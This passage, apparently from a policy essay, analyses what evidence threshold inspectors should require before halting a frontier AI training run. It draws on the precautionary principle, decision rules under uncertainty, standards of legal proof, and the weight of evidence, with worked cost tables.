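| Chance that halting causes the disaster | Damage of $10 trillion | Damage of $100 trillion | Damage of $10 quadrillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.6% | 0.006% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 2.6% | 2% |
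| 0.1% | 26% | 21% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 106% | 101% | Just over 100% |

If halting could itself cause the disaster, the threshold approaches h / (q × e) as the damage grows, rather than falling towards zero. This is because greater damage raises the expected harm from halting as well as from continuing, as in Kaplow's point about high stakes. In this example, a 0.5% chance that halting causes the disaster would cancel the whole benefit of a halt, even if inspectors were certain the model was dangerous.

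Sunstein's criticism has less force against weaker versions of the precautionary principle. The United Nations World Charter for Nature of 1982 would have stopped activities whose possible harms "are not fully understood", which would rule out all frontier training. The weaker Rio Declaration of 1992 applies only to threats of serious or irreversible damage. It says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures, so governments still have to compare costs.

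The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has defended a version that applies only under conditions taken from John Rawls's discussion of maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision-makers must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum they can secure, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, which excludes the mugger.

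A two-week halt that binds every developer could meet these conditions, because everyone keeps the existing models and no rival gets ahead. A halt of several years would often fail the second condition, since people who are ill now may care a great deal about what they would gain from new medicines. A halt by one country alone could fail the third, because its worst outcome might be a catastrophe caused by a rival. Where the risks of halting and continuing are comparable, Sunstein's objection defeats a low threshold. But a developer who relies on that objection should have to give evidence that halting is dangerous, just as inspectors must give evidence that the model is dangerous.

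### Thresholds without reliable numbers

All these calculations depend on q, the chance that a missed capability leads to disaster. Nobody has the data to estimate q, so stating the threshold as 6% suggests more knowledge than anyone has.

Climate economists have had the same argument. Joseph Stiglitz and Nicholas Stern told The Intercept that when there is extreme risk "we cannot pretend" to know the probabilities. Weitzman similarly objected that economists had estimated damage by fitting a simple curve to the effects of mild warming and extending it to extreme temperatures. Other curves fit the mild cases equally well but give enormously different losses in the extreme ones. Estimating what a powerful AI model could do from experience with weaker ones has the same problem.

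Maximin works badly for halts, although it seems to avoid the problem by using no probabilities. If a halt were sure to prevent the disaster, its worst outcome would be a loss of $3 billion, and inspectors would have to stop every run that could conceivably be dangerous, however well it did in tests. If a halt removes only half the risk, the disaster can still happen. The worst outcome of halting is then the disaster plus the $3 billion loss, so inspectors would never halt a run.

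Less extreme rules use a range of values. Suppose experts agree only that q lies between the two values used earlier, 0.1% and 10%. The most cautious inspectors would apply the 0.6% threshold, while those who wanted a halt to be worthwhile at every plausible value would apply the 60% threshold. Inspectors could also minimise their greatest possible regret, meaning how much worse their choice turns out than the best alternative. This would give a threshold of about 1.2%, the same as using the average of the two values of q.

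Analysts who use robust decision rules look for an option that does tolerably well across the whole range. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and inspectors can also require the monitoring described earlier, which costs $2 billion and removes 40% of the risk. The halt removes half of whatever risk remains. The table gives expected losses, including the cost of each measure.

| Option | Loss if q is 0.1% | Loss if q is 10% | Greatest regret |
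|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | $1 billion | $100 billion | $65 billion |
| Monitor | $2.6 billion | $62 billion | $27 billion |
| Halt for two weeks | $3.5 billion | $53 billion | $18 billion |
| Monitor and halt | $5.3 billion | $35 billion | $4.3 billion |

Using both measures is never more than $4.3 billion worse than the best option, so inspectors can defend it without agreeing on q. But they still have to agree on the range of plausible values for q. If the highest were 1% instead of 10%, monitoring alone would have the smallest maximum regret, at $1.6 billion. A party that wanted more halts could therefore argue for a higher upper limit.

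Uncertainty about the inputs is a good reason to distrust a precise threshold, but not a reason to set a high one. Inspectors who refuse to name a number still apply a threshold when they decide which runs to halt. A treaty could give a broad range, such as 2% to 10%, and require a less disruptive measure at the bottom and a halt at the top.

### Moral limits on calculating verdicts

Some critics would object to a calculated threshold even if all the numbers were known. Tribe set out the four-outcome formula in a 1971 article, where he argued that juries should not use mathematics to decide guilt. He feared that evidence with a number attached would crowd out evidence without one. He also argued that asking jurors for a probability of guilt before they had heard the evidence would undermine the presumption of innocence. Every legal system convicts some innocent people by mistake, but Tribe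 thought it was morally different for a society to announce in advance how large a risk of this it would accept.

Walen (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, counts Tribe among the "maximalists", who want the criminal standard to protect innocent people as much as possible without making convictions impossible. Walen rejects their arguments but also rejects setting the standard by its overall consequences. That method sometimes gives a threshold well below 50%. The state is then locking people up because they might be dangerous, and calling it punishment is a "fig leaf".

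Walen's alternative is a theory of retribution, in which the state may punish people only if they deserve it. Until desert is established, the state may not count the benefits of deterring crime or keeping criminals off the streets. The standard of proof determines whether desert is established, so those benefits cannot help to set the standard either. Walen instead weighs the value of giving guilty people what they deserve against the harm of punishing innocent people, and arrives at a high standard, though not the highest possible.

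This argument does not apply to a training halt, because a halt is not a punishment that someone must deserve. Its whole purpose is to prevent harm, so the calculation should include prevention. Walen treats even preventive detention as a separate question, and a company with idle chips has a much weaker complaint than a detained person. The argument does apply to fines and public accusations, which is another reason to require stronger proof for those than for a halt.

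One part of Walen's account applies well to halting AI training. In that account, a state that convicts an innocent person under the right standard is not blameworthy, but it has still wronged that person and owes them compensation. A developer that loses $3 billion to a reasonable halt that proves unnecessary could similarly claim compensation, which supports the fund described earlier.

Tribe's worry about numbers also applies here, though it could favour either side. A developer can document the cost of a halt to the nearest million, while the harm from a missed capability is mostly guesswork, so officials may give the documented figure too much weight. His objection to announcing an acceptable risk takes a different form here, because a government that sets a threshold of 6% announces that it will let a run continue when there is a 5% chance that the model has the dangerous capability.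 Most of the people who bear that risk have not agreed to it, and they might reasonably ask for a lower threshold.

### Probabilities that rest on little evidence

Suppose inspectors estimate a 15% chance that each of two models is dangerous. They base one estimate on a single short test and the other on months of varied work. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the weight of evidence, roughly how much of it there is, from the probability it supports. Many people feel that a decision-maker should be slower to act on the estimate from the single test than on the one from months of work.

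In an example well known to lawyers, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. The chance that any given spectator got in without paying is 50.1%, which meets the civil standard, yet it seems wrong to make someone pay damages on that evidence alone, because the figure has nothing to do with what that person did. A treaty that halted untested models because 8% of similar models had been dangerous would invite the same complaint.

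The complaint is strong when a court assigns blame but weaker when health officials take precautions, such as quarantining everyone on a ship after a few passengers fall ill. Requiring weighty evidence would also favour developers that do poor testing. Some of the two-tier standards that Jellema discusses have the same problem.

Inspectors should treat the two models with a 15% probability the same way if they must make a single decision that they cannot postpone, because the expected losses are the same. The weight of evidence matters when they can wait and learn more. In the earlier two-stage example, the first model's probability would rise to 61% if it failed a good test and fall to 2% if it passed, so inspectors should pause that run for two weeks to test it. If inspectors would learn almost nothing from further tests of the second model, they should let its run continue, because a pause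 for testing would waste $3 billion and 15% is below the 26% needed for a full eight-week halt.

In this case, thin evidence is a reason to pause a run but a poor reason to keep it stopped for long, because the pause is valuable only if it leads to better evidence. An order based on a single short test should name the further tests inspectors will do, and it should lapse if they don't do them.
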